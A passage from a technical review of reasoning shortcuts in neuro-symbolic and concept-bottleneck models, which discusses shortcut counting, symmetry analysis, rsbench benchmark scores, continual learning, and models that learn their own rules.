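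These results are about the worst case. Takemura and colleagues' solver took about half a second or less on each of eight rsbench tasks, but it stopped at 10,000 mappings and reached that limit on both driving tasks. For those two tasks, the researchers gave it only a few synthetic examples in place of the training data. Fewer examples leave more mappings, so a count of zero would have been conclusive, but a count above 10,000 may be much lower with the full data.

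A simpler test, which can find shortcuts but can't rule them out, is to exchange two values in the intended mapping and check whether the rules still hold. If they do, the task has a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues show that a task can still have shortcuts when every such exchange breaks a rule. Their counterexample is the clock-face case, in which every reading can shift together. The symbols A, B and C stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require B to be one more than A and C to be one more than B, with 0 coming after 2. Exchanging any two values breaks a rule, but reading A, B and C as 1, 2, 0 or as 2, 0, 1 satisfies both rules. Telling the network the value of any one symbol removes both shortcuts.

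Another of their examples has four digits, 0 to 3, and two sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Eight mappings give each digit a different value and satisfy both sums. Telling the network which digit is the 0 leaves two mappings, and also telling it which is the 1 leaves only the intended mapping. He and Li's bound on the concept error falls from 100% to 50% and then to zero.

Takemura and colleagues' theorems consider only mappings that give every digit a different value, so a task that counts as "shortcut-free" can still have shortcuts that give two digits the same value. One standard test uses the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Only the intended mapping satisfies all four sums with five different values, so the task counts as shortcut-free. But a network can also read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and get every sum right. The paper reports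 both counts, zero shortcuts if the digits must have different values and two if they need not. Training on labels doesn't stop a network from reading two digits as the same value, so the larger count is safer to use.

When the solver finds shortcuts, Takemura and colleagues' repair procedure picks one, fixes the value of a concept that the shortcut gets wrong, and searches again. For BDD-OIA this took 21 steps, one for every concept, so the rules saved no annotation. On SDD-OIA, a synthetic version of the same driving task, the procedure failed even after 100 steps. Weak constraints, which they blame, do not explain this failure, because the procedure never needs to fix the same concept twice and should have fixed every concept after 21 steps.

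### What symmetry explains

Takemura and colleagues trace shortcuts to *symmetries*, which are ways of relabelling the concept values that keep every valid solution valid. On the clock face, adding 1 to every value is a symmetry. If a symmetry turns one shortcut into another, the two are the same confusion with different labels, and a developer can deal with them together.

Their definition applies one relabelling to all the concepts at once. Xu (2026) points out in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that this does not work for the four rsbench tasks whose concepts are of different kinds. One of them, CLE4EVR, shows rendered objects with two possible colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes, and there is no rule for which shape corresponds to "red".

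The obvious workaround is to pad the shorter lists and match values by their position in the configuration file. Xu tried this on CLE4EVR's rule that two objects must have the same colour, shape and material. Twelve combinations satisfy the rule, which makes 66 pairs. With the padded lists, symmetry failed to connect 60 of the 66 pairs, but it connected all of them when each concept had its own relabelling. The padded result also depended on the order in which the file listed the shapes. Xu says that Takemura and colleagues' paper does not explain how they combined the different lists of values, but does not say that their published counts are wrong.

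For yes-or-no concepts the only possible relabelling is a flip, and Xu proves exactly when flips connect all the solutions. For example, an XOR of 1 has two solutions, 01 and 10, and flipping both bits turns each into the other. In the car's rule, however, "stop" follows from a pedestrian, a red light, or both. Flipping both concepts turns "pedestrian alone" into "red light alone", but it also turns "both" into "neither", which means "go". No flip keeps all three combinations within "stop", so a developer who searched this rule for symmetries would find none, but the model could still confuse pedestrians with red lights.

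Xu also analysed the full driving rules that BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA share. Twenty of the 21 concepts are free, and the last, a clear road, follows from four of the others. Of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, 812,250 lead to the label "stop, with no turn allowed". The only flip that preserves any of the possible labels is that of the concept "follow". The rules mention "follow" as a reason to drive forward, but its value never changes the answer, because the car has to stop whenever the road isn't clear. No number of labels that obey these rules can therefore teach a model what "follow" means. Symmetry explains almost nothing else. It leaves 99.9999% of the pairs of combinations with the same "stop" label unconnected, including "pedestrian alone" and "red light alone".

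### Which shortcut will training find?

The number of possible shortcuts doesn't show how likely a model is to learn one. If one network reads both digits in an addition task and can learn any mapping, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ mappings get every sum right. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, it would almost never produce the intended one. Yet some of the DeepProbLog and Semantic Loss models in the 2023 experiments avoided a shortcut, so training must be more likely to produce some mappings than others.

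Xu looked for such preferences by training ten models on each digit arithmetic task and recording every case where the answer was right but the digits were wrong. There were 94 such cases in 40,000 evaluations, all of them multiplications with the answer 0. If one digit is 0, the model can misread the other as anything and still get the product right. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took over the role of 0, all the errors occurred with 7 instead.

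The models could have made similar errors on twelve other answers that come from two equal digits as well as from two different ones (4 is both 2 × 2 and 1 × 4), but none of these answers produced a shortcut. Xu also calculated how many shortcuts to expect if each model misread the two digits independently at its usual rate. The calculation correctly placed them at the answer 0, but it predicted 6.2 per model, and the actual average was 9.4. The rule therefore accounts for where the errors occurred, and training made them about 50% more frequent than independent misreading would. However, these were scattered misreadings of individual digits, so they are only indirect evidence about how training chooses between whole groundings, such as one in which a car always reports pedestrians as red lights.

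## What did the benchmark measurements find?

Counting shortcuts shows what could go wrong with a task, but not what trained models actually learn. Bortolotti and colleagues measured this in 2024, when they released rsbench. They trained five kinds of model on three tasks, ten times each from different random starting points, and compared the predicted labels and concepts with the true ones.

### Five models, three tasks

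DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used rules the researchers supplied. The concept bottleneck model learned a linear step from concepts to labels. A plain network predicted the label directly from the image. The fifth model used CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. The researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained a small network to predict the labels from its output. All of these networks are small by the standards of 2026.

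All five models learned from labels. Only the bottleneck model also received concept annotations, because without them it would be an ordinary network. It got 100 annotated examples for the digit task (covering only the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9), 20 for the pattern task (covering red, square and circle) and about 700 for the driving task (covering nine of the task's 21 concepts). The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by the label score on validation data, so the selection did not favour models with good concepts.

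The digit task is the version of addition with only 16 of the 100 digit pairs in the training set, so a model can exchange the meanings of even and odd digits. In the pattern task, Kand-Logic, each input is three pictures of three figures each. Each figure is a red, yellow or blue square, triangle or circle. The answer is "yes" if the three pictures share a pattern, for example if each contains exactly two figures of the same colour, or if each contains three different shapes. The rule treats shapes and colours alike, so a model can report every shape as a colour and every colour as a shape and still answer correctly.

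The driving task, SDD-OIA, uses computer-generated street scenes, including 6,820 for training. It has the same 21 concepts and traffic rules as BDD-OIA, and the model must decide whether driving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right are each allowed. Bortolotti and colleagues built it because a generator can produce scenes to test a new rule, whereas BDD-OIA is a fixed set of photographs.

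### How the scores work

The main score is *macro F1*. For one value of a concept, such as the digit 3, precision (P) is the share of the model's predicted 3s that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of actual 3s that the model classifies as 3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all values, with rare values counting as much as common ones. If 10 of 100 street scenes contain a pedestrian and a model predicts "no pedestrian" for all 100, its accuracy is 90%. But its F1 is 0.95 for "no pedestrian" and 0 for "pedestrian", so its macro F1 is only 0.47.

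*Concept collapse* is the share of the available concept values that a model never uses:

collapse = 1 − p/m

Here m is the number of values and p is how many of them the model predicts at least once. A model that reads every digit as 1, 3, 5 or 7 uses four of the ten values, so its collapse is 0.6. High collapse is a sign of bad concepts, but a model with low collapse can also have bad concepts. For example, a model that swaps 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on misreads every digit but has a collapse of 0.

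For the driving task, collapse counts whole concept vectors, and m includes every vector that occurs in the test images or the model's predictions. If the images contain 100 different vectors and the model predicts 100 others, the collapse is 0.5, although the model uses as many vectors as there are in the data. Collapse on the driving task is therefore not directly comparable with collapse on the other two tasks.

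### The scores

| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| | Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| | Plain network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| | CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Patterns | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
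| | Concept bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| | Plain network | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Simulated driving | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| | Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| | Plain network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| | CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

DeepProbLog on the digit sums is the clearest case of a reasoning shortcut. It gets almost all the sums right while using about four of the ten digits and misreading nearly all the images. On the patterns, CLIP has a smaller but still large gap between its answer score (0.99) and its concept score (0.32).

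The bottleneck model, the only one with concept annotations, had the best concept score on every task, as expected. Its 0.61 on the driving task is the highest in the table. On the digits, the annotations did not help much beyond the concepts they covered. The bottleneck model scored 0.44, while a model that read the four annotated digits perfectly and no others would score about 0.40.

Concept scores need to be compared with random guessing, which scores about 0.10 on ten digits and about 0.33 on three shapes or three colours, if all of them are equally common. On the patterns, Logic Tensor Networks, the plain network and CLIP did no better than guessing. DeepProbLog did worse than guessing on both tasks. This fits a consistent misreading, because a model that has swapped two concepts gets both wrong every time, while guessing is sometimes right by chance.

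The driving task has the highest baseline because, for most of its concepts, one answer is right most of the time. In Bortolotti and colleagues' appendix, one way of extracting concepts from the plain network gave almost the same 21 answers for every image (its collapse was 0.99) and still scored 0.42. The scores between 0.43 and 0.49 for four of the five models are therefore little better than giving the same answers every time, although they are much higher than the 0.06 on the digits.

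### Which of these failures are shortcuts?

The table supports a narrower conclusion than the heading Bortolotti and colleagues give their discussion of it, "All tasks succeed in inducing RSs [reasoning shortcuts] across all models". A shortcut gives the right labels by definition, but label F1 reaches 0.87 or more in only six of the 15 rows.

Some of the other rows show models that failed to learn the task. Logic Tensor Networks scored 0.66 on the digit sums, but Marconato and colleagues reached 98.1% in 2023 with the same kind of model on the same 16 pairs, so the lower score probably reflects a difficulty in training. The plain network's average of 0.57 on the digits had a standard deviation of 0.38, so its scores must have varied widely between runs.

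On the patterns, the bottleneck model shows the reverse of a shortcut, with the best concepts of the five models but a label score of 0.36. That is about what a model gets by always giving the same answer to a yes-or-no question (0.33 if the answers are equally common). Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the low score to the linear layer, which can only add up weighted concepts, while the pattern rule requires checking whether figures match.

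DeepProbLog's 0.80 on the driving task reflects two kinds of concept error. Its rules are fixed and correct, so every wrong label must come from a wrong concept. Better training on the labels could in principle remove the concept errors that cause wrong labels. Only the errors that leave the label correct are shortcuts.

Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning shortcuts are not well defined for networks with no explicit rules, such as the plain network and CLIP. These two models also have no concept layer, so the researchers extracted concepts with TCAV, which finds a direction for each concept in the network's activations. They counted a concept as present in an image if a small step in that direction would raise the network's output. But a step towards "red light" can raise the score for "stop" in a scene that has no red light, so this procedure does not quite measure whether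 the network has detected one.

The researchers also caution that TCAV works only if a straight boundary separates activations with the concept from those without it, and that it can misjudge the network's concepts even when TCAV's classifiers do well on new examples. They attribute the low collapse of the plain network and CLIP partly to noise from TCAV, and they warn in the appendix that TCAV can also overestimate collapse. The collapse measurements for these two models, whether high or low, are therefore not good evidence about them.

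The researchers repeated the extraction at every layer of the plain network. On the patterns, the concept score was between 0.31 and 0.34 at all seven layers, and on the driving task it was between 0.43 and 0.45 at all eight. These scores are near the guessing level, which could mean that the network does not represent the concepts or that TCAV cannot find them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the concept scores of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, whose concepts can be read directly, are stronger evidence.

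On the pattern task, DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the bottleneck model received the figures one at a time, already cut out and rescaled, whereas the plain network and CLIP received whole pictures. This made recognising shapes and colours easier for the three models with an explicit concept layer, but two of them still did no better than guessing.

### Two smaller experiments

An experiment with the exclusive-or of four bits is easier to interpret, because the models solved the task. Each bit had its own network, and each model was run five times. DeepProbLog got 99% of the labels right but only 51% of the bits. The bottleneck model, this time without concept annotations, got 95% of the labels and 50% of the bits.

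Bortolotti and colleagues conclude from the 50% average that the models have no preference between the intended reading and the shortcut. But DeepProbLog probably flipped two of the four bits in every run, so no run learned the intended reading. With a separate network for each bit, a model still gets every label right if it flips an even number of bits. There are eight ways to do that: flipping none (100% of bits correct), flipping all four (0%), or flipping one of the six possible pairs (50%). A mix of runs that flipped none and runs that flipped all four could also average 50%, but those runs would have differed enormously, and DeepProbLog's standard deviation was only 6 percentage points. Flipping a pair is also the most likely outcome if training picks one of the eight ways at random.

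In the other experiment, models saw eight handwritten digits and predicted whether the first two have the same sum as the next two, and whether the fifth and sixth have the same product as the last two. The plain network and the bottleneck model both scored 0.75 for label accuracy and 0.67 for label F1. A model would get these scores if it answered one question perfectly and always gave the same answer to the other, assuming that "yes" and "no" are equally common there. Their concept scores were 0.03 and 0.11, but a low concept score need not indicate a shortcut when the label scores are this low.

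### An ambulance that may cross red lights

Shortcuts are most harmful when the rules change, so the researchers also tested the driving models on 1,000 new scenes under the ambulance rule, which uses the same concepts but lets the vehicle cross red lights in an emergency.

| Model | Concept F1 | Label F1, original rule | Label F1, changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
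| DeepProbLog | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Plain network | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

All five models did worse under the changed rule. The plain network had the best label score under the original rule, but its score fell by half when the rule changed. A developer who compared the models only on the original rule would have picked the one that failed most badly under the changed rule.

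The table does not suggest that bad concepts caused these losses, because models with better concepts did not generally lose less. The bottleneck model has the best concepts but the worst score under the changed rule, while CLIP has the worst concepts and the best score. Of the two models with written rules, DeepProbLog has slightly better concepts but lost more (0.18 against 0.10).

Part of the explanation is that the test measures different things in different models. An engineer can replace the rule in DeepProbLog or in a Logic Tensor Network, and then the new labels are wrong only where the concepts are wrong, so the test does measure these two models' concepts. The bottleneck model, the plain network and CLIP have no written rule to replace. Unless someone retrains them, they keep applying whatever they learned, and their score depends partly on how often the old and new rules agree.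 Correct concepts help the bottleneck model little if its linear layer still applies the old traffic law to them.

Neither the plain network nor CLIP has a rule or a concept layer, so the gap between them must have another cause. The plain network learned only from 6,820 rendered scenes, whereas CLIP had already learned from a very large collection of images and captions, which probably helped it handle unfamiliar scenes. The plain network's results also varied much more between runs (a spread of 0.19) than CLIP's (0.06).

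### Real driving photographs

Rendered scenes and handwritten digits might exaggerate the problem. In an earlier test on photographs, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA in 2023. They chose it because it was the only one of their three systems that guarantees compliance with the traffic rules. Over ten runs, its mean F1 was 71.4% on labels and 39.4% on concepts. For some actions, the model gave every scene the same concept vector, regardless of what was on the road.

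The 39.4% is less dramatic when compared with the scores of models trained with full annotation on these photographs. When the researchers trained the concept extractor on all the concept annotations and then froze it, it reached 60.3%. A bottleneck model that Sawada and Nakamura had designed for this dataset reached 62.1% on concepts and 70.8% on labels. The practical ceiling for concepts was therefore about 60% at the time, and training on labels alone lowered the score by about 20 points. Part of the remaining error comes from the annotations, because in many scenes where turning left is allowed, the annotators marked the concepts that would justify the turn as absent.

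DeepProbLog had a lower label score with the extractor with full annotation, 64.8% against 71.4%. Better concepts led to worse labels here, which should not happen if the rules are correct and the annotations reliable. A model trained on labels therefore gains accuracy by departing from the annotated concepts, and selecting a model for this task by its label score will tend to favor one with worse concepts.

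### Learning tasks one after another

In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to concepts when a model learns several tasks in sequence, which lets a developer extend it to new situations without starting again. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. The usual remedy is *replay*, in which the developer stores some old examples and mixes them into the new training data.

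One of their three tests is a control that they designed to have no shortcuts. It splits digit addition into nine tasks with two sums each, starting with the sums 0 and 1. When DeepProbLog trained on all nine tasks together, it got about 96% of the sums and 99% of the digits right, with no annotated digits. An inability to learn digits from sums therefore does not explain its poor concepts on the 16-pair task.

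Having the rule of addition built in also helped when the tasks came one at a time. With the best standard replay method, DeepProbLog ended with 68% of the sums and 81% of the digits right. A bottleneck model with annotations for 10% of the examples ended with 19% of the sums and 53% of the digits right. DeepProbLog keeps the rule because it is fixed, while the bottleneck model has to learn it and then loses it.

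The picture changed when the researchers allowed shortcuts. Their second test has two tasks. The first contains only even digits, in four sums:

- 0 + 6 = 6
- 4 + 6 = 10
- 2 + 8 = 10
- 4 + 8 = 12

The second task contains all the sums of two odd digits. In the first task, how a model reads the 4 determines how it must read the other digits, and any value from 4 to 9 works, so six mappings fit. Trained models very often learned the mapping that reads 4 as 9, and therefore 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3. Marconato and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between handwritten 4s and 9s. When several shortcuts fit the rules equally well, the appearance of the images can determine which one a model learns.

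After simple continued training, without replay, the model got 59.9% of the sums and 49.4% of the digits right. A model that read every odd digit correctly and every even digit as an odd one would be expected to get about half the digits right. On new combinations, such as an even digit plus an odd one, the trained model got 10.7% of the sums right. Without concept annotations, none of the eight methods compared got more than 13% of these new sums right.

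In the third test, CLE4EVR, the model sees two rendered objects and has to decide whether they have the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. There are ten colours and ten shapes, but each of the five tasks uses only two of each. After the last task, the model trained with replay got 85.3% of the labels right but only 10.2% of the concepts, about what guessing among ten values would give.

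This happens because objects from different tasks never appear together in training. A model has to tell grey from red in the first task and green from blue in the second, but nothing prevents it from using the same name for grey and green. To expose this, the researchers made 300 pictures that paired objects in combinations that had not occurred in training. The two objects always differed in both colour and shape, but the model recognised this in only 26.3% of the pictures and wrongly reported a match in the rest.

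### Later runs on the same tasks

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained the standard systems on rsbench tasks again to compare them with their own repair. Without the repair, DeepProbLog's concept scores were close to those from 2024, at 0.04 on the digit sums (0.06 in 2024) and 0.25 on the patterns (unchanged). The Semantic Loss, which the 2024 experiments had not included, scored 0.04 and 0.20 on the same tasks. Coherent by Construction Networks scored 0.01 on the digit sums.

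In 2024, Logic Tensor Networks showed no collapse on the patterns, the only exception among the neuro-symbolic results. In the 2025 runs, their collapse was 0.64 and their concept score fell from 0.35 to 0.22. The difference is probably due to an extra training term in the 2024 settings, which rewarded this model for using all the concept values equally. The term spread the predictions over all the shapes and colours without making them correct.

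Concept scores have improved when models are repaired. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method, which uses one annotated image per concept value, raised DeepProbLog's concept score to 0.96 on the digits and 0.94 on the patterns. On BDD-OIA, with 126 annotated images, it raised the score only from 0.08 to 0.16.

That 0.08 is far below the 39.4% that Marconato and colleagues measured for DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA two years earlier. A difference in how the papers average F1 could account for much of the gap. A model that reports a rare concept as absent in every scene scores 0 if F1 counts only "present", and almost 0.5 if it averages over "present" and "absent". The papers may also have used different networks to process the photographs. Both scores show that concepts learned from labels alone are poor on real driving scenes, but we can't tell from them whether the concepts got better or worse between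 2023 and 2025.

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues describe rsbench as the first standardised suite for measuring reasoning shortcuts and add that the field still lacks benchmarks for highly challenging settings.

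## Do models that learn their own rules do better?

For most of the models discussed so far, a developer wrote the rules, so training only had to find the concepts. A concept bottleneck model also has to learn how the concepts lead to the label. So do some neuro-symbolic systems, such as Deep Symbolic Learning, which fills in a truth table during training. These models can be used where nobody can write the rules down, but they have more ways to fit the labels for the wrong reasons, because the concepts, the rules, or both may be wrong.

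In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues extended the theory of reasoning shortcuts to learned rules and tested it on six kinds of model. When the labels left the concepts ambiguous, learning the rules usually made the concepts worse.

### Subtracting instead of adding

In the main example, a model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd (label 1) or even (label 0). The training set has pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one, but no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one.

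A model can fit all of these examples by reducing each digit to its parity, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and subtracting the second from the first:

| Pair | Model's concepts | Difference | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| odd, odd | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| odd, even | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| even, odd (not in training) | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |

On the unseen pair the model outputs −1, which is not even a possible label.

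A neuro-symbolic predictor with the correct rule can also reduce the digits to their parities. Its concepts are then as bad as the subtracting model's, but it labels every pair correctly, including the unseen one, because its rule adds the two values and checks whether the result is odd.

### Why renaming is harmless and merging is not

Concepts learned without annotations have no names, so they only have to be correct up to a reordering and a reversible renaming. Bortolotti and colleagues say that a model has the *intended semantics* if its concepts meet this condition and its inference layer undoes the reordering and renaming before it applies the true rule. If α is the concept remapping, β the learned rule, β* the true rule, P the reordering and ψ the renaming, the two conditions are:

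α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

When the model applies β to α(g), the renaming and reordering cancel out, leaving β*(g). The model therefore gives the right label for every combination of concepts, including those not in the training data.

One of their bottleneck models, trained only on the sums of two digits, learned a harmless renaming of the digits. It used the value "0" for the digit 4, "1" for 3 and "2" for 6. In its learned table, "0" plus "0" makes 8 and "0" plus "1" makes 7. Once a person replaces each value with the digit it stands for, the table is ordinary addition. With a fixed addition rule, the same renaming would have produced wrong sums.

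If a model merges several digits into one value, for example by reading every even digit as 0, its concepts do not distinguish a 2 from a 4, so no rule applied afterwards can separate them. A person cannot translate the 0 into a digit either, because it stands for five digits.

A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a model that fits the labels perfectly but lacks the intended semantics. In the parity task, the concepts, the rule, or both can be wrong. A model that reads only parities but adds them correctly has wrong concepts and a usable rule. A model that reads every digit correctly but has the wrong answers for even-odd pairs has good concepts and a wrong rule. The subtracting model has wrong concepts and a wrong rule.

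### Counting joint shortcuts

The formula for counting shortcuts now runs over pairs of a remapping and a rule:

number of deterministic joint shortcuts = Σ_(α,β) 1{β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the data} − C

C is the number of pairs that have the intended semantics. If the rule is fixed in advance, only one such pair remains, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

Bortolotti and colleagues counted the shortcuts for small versions of the parity task, with every pair of digits in the data and one network reading both digits. With four digit values, there are 63 shortcuts if the rule is given and about 111,000 if the model learns it. With eight values, the counts rise to about 262,000 and 5 × 10²⁰. (They describe the four-value range as 0 to 4, but the counts match 0 to 3.)

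Most of this gap comes from truth-table entries that the model never uses. With four digit values, the table has 16 entries. A model that merges the digits into two values uses only four of them, and the other 12 can be filled in 2¹² = 4,096 ways without changing any prediction. If tables that differ only in unused entries count as one, there are only about 120 joint shortcuts for four values. For eight values there are about 4.2 million, which is 16 times as many as with a given rule.

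By a hand count, all 120 merge at least two digits. If a model gives each digit its own value, the 16 pairs in the data determine the whole table, so the model can differ from the intended one only by renaming.

### When labels are enough

A version of the guarantee for models with fixed rules also holds for models that learn their rules. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that reaches maximum likelihood has the intended semantics, meaning that its concepts and rules are correct up to renaming. The proof assumes that each input determines its concepts, that each concept vector has one label, and that the inference layer satisfies extremality (in the strict form used in the published paper).

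Addition satisfies the condition when one network reads both digits and every pair is in the data. If the model merges 2 and 3, it must give 2 + 5 and 3 + 5 the same answer, so at least one will be wrong. In the parity task, 2 and 4 lead to the same label whatever the other digit is, so merging them causes no errors on the training data.

Bottleneck models meet the theorem's assumptions only approximately. They end in a softmax, which never gives a label a probability of exactly 1, so they can approach maximum likelihood but never reach it. They can also violate extremality. In one model trained on addition, extremality held for 95% of pairs of concept vectors with different labels, and the other 5% violated it by at most 0.0014.

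### What the trained models learned

The experiments included DeepProbLog, which received the correct rules, and five models that learned their own: a bottleneck model, Deep Symbolic Learning, a variant of it that uses probabilities instead of degrees of truth, an ensemble of that variant (one learned rule table with several concept extractors), and a Self-Explainable Neural Network. The Self-Explainable Neural Network computes a separate set of concept weights for each input and has to reconstruct the input from its concepts.

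None of the models in the main comparison received concept annotations. Each used the same network to process the digits or objects one at a time, and the scores are averages over five runs.

Before scoring the concepts, the researchers renamed each model's concepts to match the true ones as closely as possible, so a model wasn't penalized for using different names. To score the rules, they translated the true concepts into the model's names, fed them to its inference layer and checked the labels it predicted. All the scores except collapse are F1 scores.

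| Model | Addition: labels | Concepts | Rules | Parity: labels | Concepts | Collapse | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rules given) | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | – |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Probabilistic variant | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
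| Ensemble of the variant | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Self-Explainable Network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

Trained only on sums, the bottleneck model and Deep Symbolic Learning learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly and also learned the addition table, as the theorem predicts for a task without joint shortcuts.

The bottleneck model, however, needed a small extra training term that rewards the use of all the digit values. Without the term, its label score was still 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its rule score to 0.37. The theorem guarantees good concepts only at maximum likelihood, and a model with a label score of 0.98 can evidently be too far from that maximum.

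On parity, label scores remained high, but no model had a concept score above 0.49. Four of the five models that learned their rules had worse concepts than DeepProbLog, and the fifth, the Self-Explainable Network, had only slightly better ones.

The rule scores on parity are harder to interpret. They are close to 0.5, about what guessing would give. But a model that has merged the digits into two values has trained only four of the 100 entries in its rule table, and the test uses all ten digits. We should therefore expect a score near 0.5 even if the four trained entries are correct.

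In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) train concept detectors and classification layers independently with the same vocabulary of concepts, swap them, and measure how much performance drops. If a detector and its classification layer have learned to use the concepts in their own way, the detector should do badly with a different layer.

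### Rendered scenes and real streets

The third task was to sort rendered scenes of two to four objects into three classes. A scene is in the first class, for example, if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. DeepProbLog, the bottleneck model and the probabilistic variant all scored 0.99 on labels, but their concept scores were only 0.25, 0.19 and 0.22. Both models that learned their rules scored 0.01 on rules.

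The score of 0.01 is partly due to how the rules were tested. There are about 86 million possible combinations of objects, so the researchers scored the rules on 100 random ones. Most of these probably look little like the training scenes, and the score mainly shows that the learned rules do not extend to them.

Only DeepProbLog and the bottleneck model could run on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving photographs, because the other systems would have needed four tables with about two million entries each. DeepProbLog scored 0.69 on labels and 0.44 on concepts. The bottleneck model scored 0.62 on labels, 0.43 on concepts and 0.42 on rules. Bortolotti and colleagues see the same trend here as in the other tasks, but neither model's label score is high enough to show that joint shortcuts caused the poor concept scores.

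### Simplicity bias

Bortolotti and colleagues explain the high collapse on parity by *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to settle on simple functions when several fit the data. Deep Symbolic Learning and its probabilistic variant had a collapse of 0.80 with almost no variation between runs, which means they used two of the ten digit values.

Their other scores fit this pattern closely. A model that maps all even digits to one value and all odd digits to another can match only one even and one odd digit after renaming, so it would get 20% of the digits right, with a concept F1 of 0.07. The measured accuracies were 20% and 22%, and both F1 scores were 0.07.

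If training picked at random among the readings of the ten digits that fit the parity labels, this result, a reading that uses just two values, would turn up about once in nine million runs. A reading fits the labels as long as it never gives an even digit and an odd digit the same value. About 834 million readings meet that condition, and only 90 of them use just two values.

So simplicity bias helps explain which shortcut the models learn, but not why shortcuts exist, which depends on the task. It also doesn't fit every failure. The Self-Explainable Network misread about half the digits even though it showed almost no collapse. The researchers attribute the lack of collapse to its more flexible inference layer. On BDD-OIA, the bottleneck model's collapse was only 0.06, though they suspect this is because the model was far from optimal.

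### Are correct concepts enough?

To test this, the researchers trained the bottleneck model on the parity task without even-odd pairs, then tested it on those pairs. They varied two kinds of help. Concept annotations gave the model the true digits for the training images, and rule examples gave its inference layer true digits with the correct label.

| Concept annotations | Rule examples | Seen pairs: labels | Seen pairs: rules | Unseen pairs: labels | Unseen pairs: rules |
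|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| All | None | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Without help, the model got almost every unseen pair wrong. All of these pairs have an odd sum, so it must have called nearly all of them even. The subtraction example predicts this failure, except that the real model can only answer even or odd, not −1.

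Correct concepts were not enough for the model to learn the correct rules. With every digit annotated, it scored 0.88 on the rules for the pairs it had seen but only 0.31 on the rules for the others, and its labels for the unseen pairs scored only 0.40. This is because 25 of the 100 pairs of digits never occur in training. A model that reads every digit perfectly can fill in those 25 entries of its table in 2²⁵ ways, about 34 million, and still fit all the training labels, but only one of these tables is correct.

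Rule examples alone did not help either, because a model with the right rule can still merge the digits. Only the model with both kinds of help did well on the unseen pairs. In the researchers' other digit experiments, full rule supervision covered every possible pair. If it did here too, the examples included the answers for the even-odd pairs, so the 0.97 does not show that the model worked out the rule for itself. Its rule score of 0.69 also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.27).

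### Which remedies stopped working?

Reading each digit separately removed every shortcut in the 2023 experiments on digit sums and three-bit parity. All the models here also read digits separately, but shortcuts remained on the parity of two digits. DeepProbLog also scored only 0.43 on concepts with the correct rule built in, so the failure is not specific to learned rules.

The researchers then tried other remedies on the bottleneck model, using the parity task with all pairs present. They annotated the digits two at a time and supplied rule examples in steps of 20%. They also tested three methods that need no annotation: reconstructing the input, spreading predictions evenly over the concept values (entropy maximisation), and giving altered copies of an image the same concepts (contrastive learning).

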